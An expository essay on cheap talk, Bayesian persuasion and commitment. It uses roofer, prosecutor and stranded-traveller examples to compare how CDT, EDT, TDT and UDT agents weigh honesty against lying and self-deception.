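Unlike a poker bluff, which puts money at risk, what economists call "cheap talk" consists of statements that take no money or effort to make and that nobody can check. If two people's interests are completely opposed, the listener learns nothing from such statements, and if their interests are identical, the speaker can simply tell the truth, as Kamenica and Lin (2024) note in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of the cases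 in between and found that a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's can give her rough but not exact information.

Suppose a roofer knows how many hours a repair will take, while the owner knows only that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. She wants to book exactly the hours needed, and he wants her to book 10 more. Each wants the booking to be as close as possible to their own target. If she believed any figure he named, he would overstate the hours by 10, so she can't take exact figures at face value.

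But she can believe him if he says only "small job" for anything under 30 hours and "large job" for anything over. She will then book 15 hours for a small job and 65 for a large one. If the job takes exactly 30 hours, he would like 40, which is 25 hours away from both bookings, so he doesn't mind which he gets. For any shorter job he prefers 15 hours and for any longer one he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie. If he wanted 25 or more extra hours, he would call every job large, and she would learn nothing.

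Both would do better if the roofer could commit to giving exact figures. She would always book the right number of hours, and he would always be just 10 short of what he wanted. A UDT roofer could offer this if she could read his policy, but a CDT roofer would add 10 hours as soon as she believed him.

By the revelation principle, whatever people can achieve in equilibrium under one set of rules, they can also achieve under rules where each of them privately reports what she knows to a mediator and has no reason to lie. In the poker game, for instance, the player could tell a machine which card she holds, and the machine could bet for her on every high card and one low card in three. She wouldn't gain by lying to the machine. But this doesn't prove that lying is pointless, because the machine would be bluffing for her, and her opponent would face exactly the same bets as before.

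The principle also assumes that the mediator will follow its instructions and that everyone knows those instructions. It doesn't imply that people tell the truth, or would benefit from doing so, when they deal with each other directly.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how much someone can gain by choosing what another person will learn. In its main example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result.

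If he finds out nothing, she acquits everyone. If his investigations settle every case, she convicts 30 defendants in 100. He can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and also for a share x of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it will point to 30 who are guilty and 70x who are not. The judge will convict all of them as long as 70x is no more than 30, so he can raise x to 3/7. She then convicts 60 defendants, of whom 30 are innocent, and acquits the other 40. (At this point she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If he needed her to be slightly more confident, he could settle for 59 convictions.)

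The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and she still does as well by convicting as by acquitting. But she gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor needs the judge to trust the report. If he could say whatever he liked, he would call every defendant guilty, and she would ignore him. Kamenica and Lin compare what he can achieve with different powers of commitment.

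| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 defendants |
|---|---|
| Say anything, without commitment | 0 |
| Commit to a rule with no random element | 30 |
| Commit to any rule | 60 |

In nearly all situations with a finite number of facts and responses, a speaker gains by committing to a rule for what to say if and only if the best such rule includes some randomness. When the listener has two possible responses and there are many possible facts, commitment doesn't help the speaker for about a quarter of all combinations of preferences. For example, a school that gains by committing to a grading policy must want to grade unfairly, giving different grades to students who are alike in every relevant way.

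It isn't obvious that the prosecutor misrepresents anything. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's version he says nothing false, because the investigation is imprecise and he reports its result accurately. But suppose he knows who is guilty and produces the same pattern of reports himself. For each innocent defendant he draws a ball from a bag of three red and four white balls, and if it is red he reports "guilty". The judge is in the same position as before, and she is right on average when she gives a defendant reported as guilty a 50% chance of being guilty. The prosecutor hasn't misrepresented his policy, but whenever he draws red he misrepresents the case, because he reports that a man is guilty when he knows the man is innocent, so that she will convict him.

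Once the judge understands the rule, "guilty" arguably just means "guilty, or innocent with a red ball", so the report is true. The same could be said of a bet in poker. The prosecutor gains the same amount whether or not this counts as lying. A prosecutor who refuses to lie can get the same 60 convictions from an imprecise investigation, as long as he arranges not to find out who is innocent. He can then mislead the judge without saying anything he knows to be false.

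### Who would keep to the rule without a law?

Suppose no law binds the prosecutor, but the judge has accurately forecast what rule he will follow. The prosecutor has drawn a white ball and knows that the defendant is innocent, so under his rule he must report "innocent", which guarantees an acquittal.

A CDT prosecutor falsely reports "guilty" because the judge's opinion of him is already settled, and if she trusts him, the lie will get him a conviction. An EDT prosecutor sees his own lie as a sign that she doesn't trust him, but he lies too, because the truth would certainly lose him the case. The judge foresees what each of them will do, so she convicts nobody on their word. Before the case, either prosecutor would have welcomed a law that punished false reports.

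A UDT prosecutor reports "innocent". He is in the same position as the agent whom Omega asks for $100, because honesty leaves him worse off now and would have helped him only if the facts or the draw had been different. Before he learns anything about the defendant, his policy of honesty gives him a 60% chance of a conviction, while a policy of lying gives him none.

TDT is harder to classify. A TDT prosecutor considers how the judge's forecast varies with his choice, but in this case her trust doesn't help him if he tells the truth. If he takes it as given that the defendant is innocent and the ball is white, he lies too. He follows the rule only if he also disregards what he has observed, as a UDT prosecutor does.

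The theories divide differently if a hundred copies of the prosecutor each handle one case, and each wants as many convictions as possible overall. A CDT copy still lies. An EDT copy follows the rule because lying would be evidence that the other copies lie too and that the judges expect it. A TDT copy follows the rule because he is choosing for all the copies, including those whose defendants are guilty.

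| What the judge's trust depends on | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing he does | Lies | Lies | Lies | Lies |
| A forecast of his rule, in a single case | Lies | Lies | Lies, if he takes the white ball as given | Tells the truth |
| A forecast of the rule that a hundred copies share | Lies | Tells the truth | Tells the truth | Tells the truth |

A UDT prosecutor can persuade a judge who doesn't fully trust him. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank that usually publishes its official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. Suppose that a prosecutor's office likewise tells the truth with probability c and otherwise reports "guilty" regardless of the facts. Out of 100 defendants, it will report guilt for the 30 who are guilty and for 70 × (1 − c) who are innocent. The judge will convict on these reports if c is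 at least 4/7, or about 57%. The office gets 60 convictions if c is exactly 4/7 and none if c is lower.

Evidence that nobody can fake sometimes makes commitment unnecessary. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* gives an example in which a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer wants it only if she is at least 75% sure it is good. The seller can always run one test, and after each test there is, say, a 50% chance that he can run another. The test passes every good product and one in five bad products. He tests as often as he can, hides the failures and shows her one pass if he has any.

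If the buyer knew the seller had run only one test, a pass would make her 83% sure that the product was good. Since he may have hidden failures, a bad product has a one in three chance of yielding a pass he can show, so she is only 75% sure. She buys, and he makes a sale two times in three, as often as under the best rule he could commit to. A CDT seller therefore does as well here as a UDT seller. But *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) finds that a sender can lose credibility when the receiver suspects undisclosed follow-up investigations.

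### Deceiving oneself

Someone who has to convince a good lie detector might do best to believe the lie. Yudkowsky remarks that Parfit's stranded traveller might wish to think in a way that made him wrongly believe he would pay the driver. If the driver is right 99% of the time and the payment is $1,000, a traveller who pays can expect $989,010, while one who sincerely believes he will pay and then doesn't can expect $990,000.

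This doesn't count against the traveller who pays, because the driver rewards a belief. Suppose two travellers would both refuse to pay once they reached the city, but one knows this about himself and the other sincerely believes he would pay. A driver who judges them by their beliefs leaves the first in the desert and rescues the second, although they would make the same decision. The problem is therefore not decision-determined. In Yudkowsky's account, defenders of CDT compare Newcomb's problem to a million-dollar prize for believing that the sky is green. The comparison fits the self-deceiving traveller better, since Newcomb's predictor responds only to what people will choose.

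An agent following any of these theories might take a pill that made it believe the sky is green if doing so would win it the million. Taking the pill would be reasonable, but it wouldn't make the belief any more accurate or show that the agent had been choosing badly.

Yudkowsky accepts that real encounters of this kind are never purely decision-determined, since some people blush more easily than others and some are wrong about how trustworthy they are. But he says the encounters have at least some "decision-contamination", because a driver has some ability to guess what a traveller will really do.

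A competent driver also cares about the traveller's beliefs only as evidence of whether the traveller will pay. In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs her $20 in food and petrol, and she hopes for a reward of $100. A sincere belief that one will pay is therefore useful to her only if at least one in five of the people who hold it do pay. If self-deception became common enough to push the rate below that, she would ignore what travellers believed about themselves and look for other signs. Yudkowsky similarly says that a wise driver would mostly ignore the body language of someone who could control it completely.

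A UDT traveller would find it hard to deceive himself. If he knows that his policy is to refuse, he can't also believe that he will pay. To believe it, he would have to hide part of his reasoning from himself, and he would then make all his other plans on the false assumption that he was about to be $1,000 poorer.

### Honesty as a policy

The usual practical argument for honesty is that people who get caught lying lose others' trust. Suppose the judge believes the prosecutor until she catches him in a lie, and never believes him again. If he always tells the truth, he wins an average of 0.3 convictions per case. A single lie about an innocent defendant gets him one extra conviction now. If lies always come to light, he loses by lying when he expects at least four more cases before this judge, because he would win an average of 1.2 convictions in four cases by telling the truth. If only one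 lie in ten comes to light, he loses by lying only when he expects at least 34 more cases.

This reason for honesty works for a CDT agent too, since its lie would cause the later losses. But it can fail if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Yudkowsky describes a CDT agent who will face Newcomb's problem five times and hopes to earn a full box in the last round by taking only one box in the first four. The predictor can work out that the agent will take both boxes in the last round, because no later round depends on that choice. It will therefore leave the opaque box empty in that round. The agent then has no reason to take only one box in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The argument still holds if the number of rounds has only an upper limit, even an enormous one.

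A CDT prosecutor with a known last case has the same problem. If the judge can predict what he will do in that case, she can presumably predict what a UDT prosecutor would do too. The UDT prosecutor can therefore keep her trust with a policy of being honest in every case, including the last.

Reputation supports simple honesty better than it supports the rule that gets 60 convictions. If a prosecutor has promised never to call an innocent person guilty, one exposed case proves that he broke his promise. Under the 60-conviction rule, half of the people he calls guilty are innocent, so the judge would have to track many cases to detect a violation. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* cites work suggesting that reputation can still nearly replace commitment under some conditions.

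An agent can gain by misleading others even when they can read its policy. In that case, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions by misleading the judge and 30 by always telling the truth, and the poker player gets 33 cents a hand by bluffing and nothing without bluffing. Others must still find the agent's signals worth acting on, but they can do so even when many of the signals are false.

How much an agent can gain by misrepresenting what it knows depends partly on what the other side can commit to. If the judge could announce, before the prosecutor chose his rule, that she would convict only after investigations that settled whether the defendant was guilty, he would run such investigations, since he prefers 30 convictions to none. She would then reach the right verdict every time. She would lose nothing by carrying out her threat, because his preferred rule leaves her no better off than acquitting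 everyone. The poker player's opponent has no comparable threat. The best he can do is hold her to 33 cents, whichever of them reveals a policy first.

The argument for honesty is weakest when strangers meet once and can't read each other. A judge who deals with many prosecutors and can't tell them apart will act on their reports if 4/7 of them always tell the truth and the rest call every defendant guilty. The honest prosecutors then get convictions in 30% of their cases and the liars in all of theirs. A UDT prosecutor whose choice had no bearing on how many others lied would join the liars, as a CDT prosecutor would. He would have no reason to wish that he decided differently, so reflective consistency doesn't require him to be honest.

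If the prosecutors all follow the same theory and reason alike, each prosecutor can't assume that the others will stay honest whatever he does. If he called every defendant guilty, the others would too, and the judge would ignore them all. They would do best if they all followed the bag-of-balls rule.

In most real encounters, others can read an agent to some extent, but honesty still isn't always the better choice. As with the traveller's payment, the closer the gain from lying is to the value of being trusted, the more accurately others must read the agent for it to do better by being honest.
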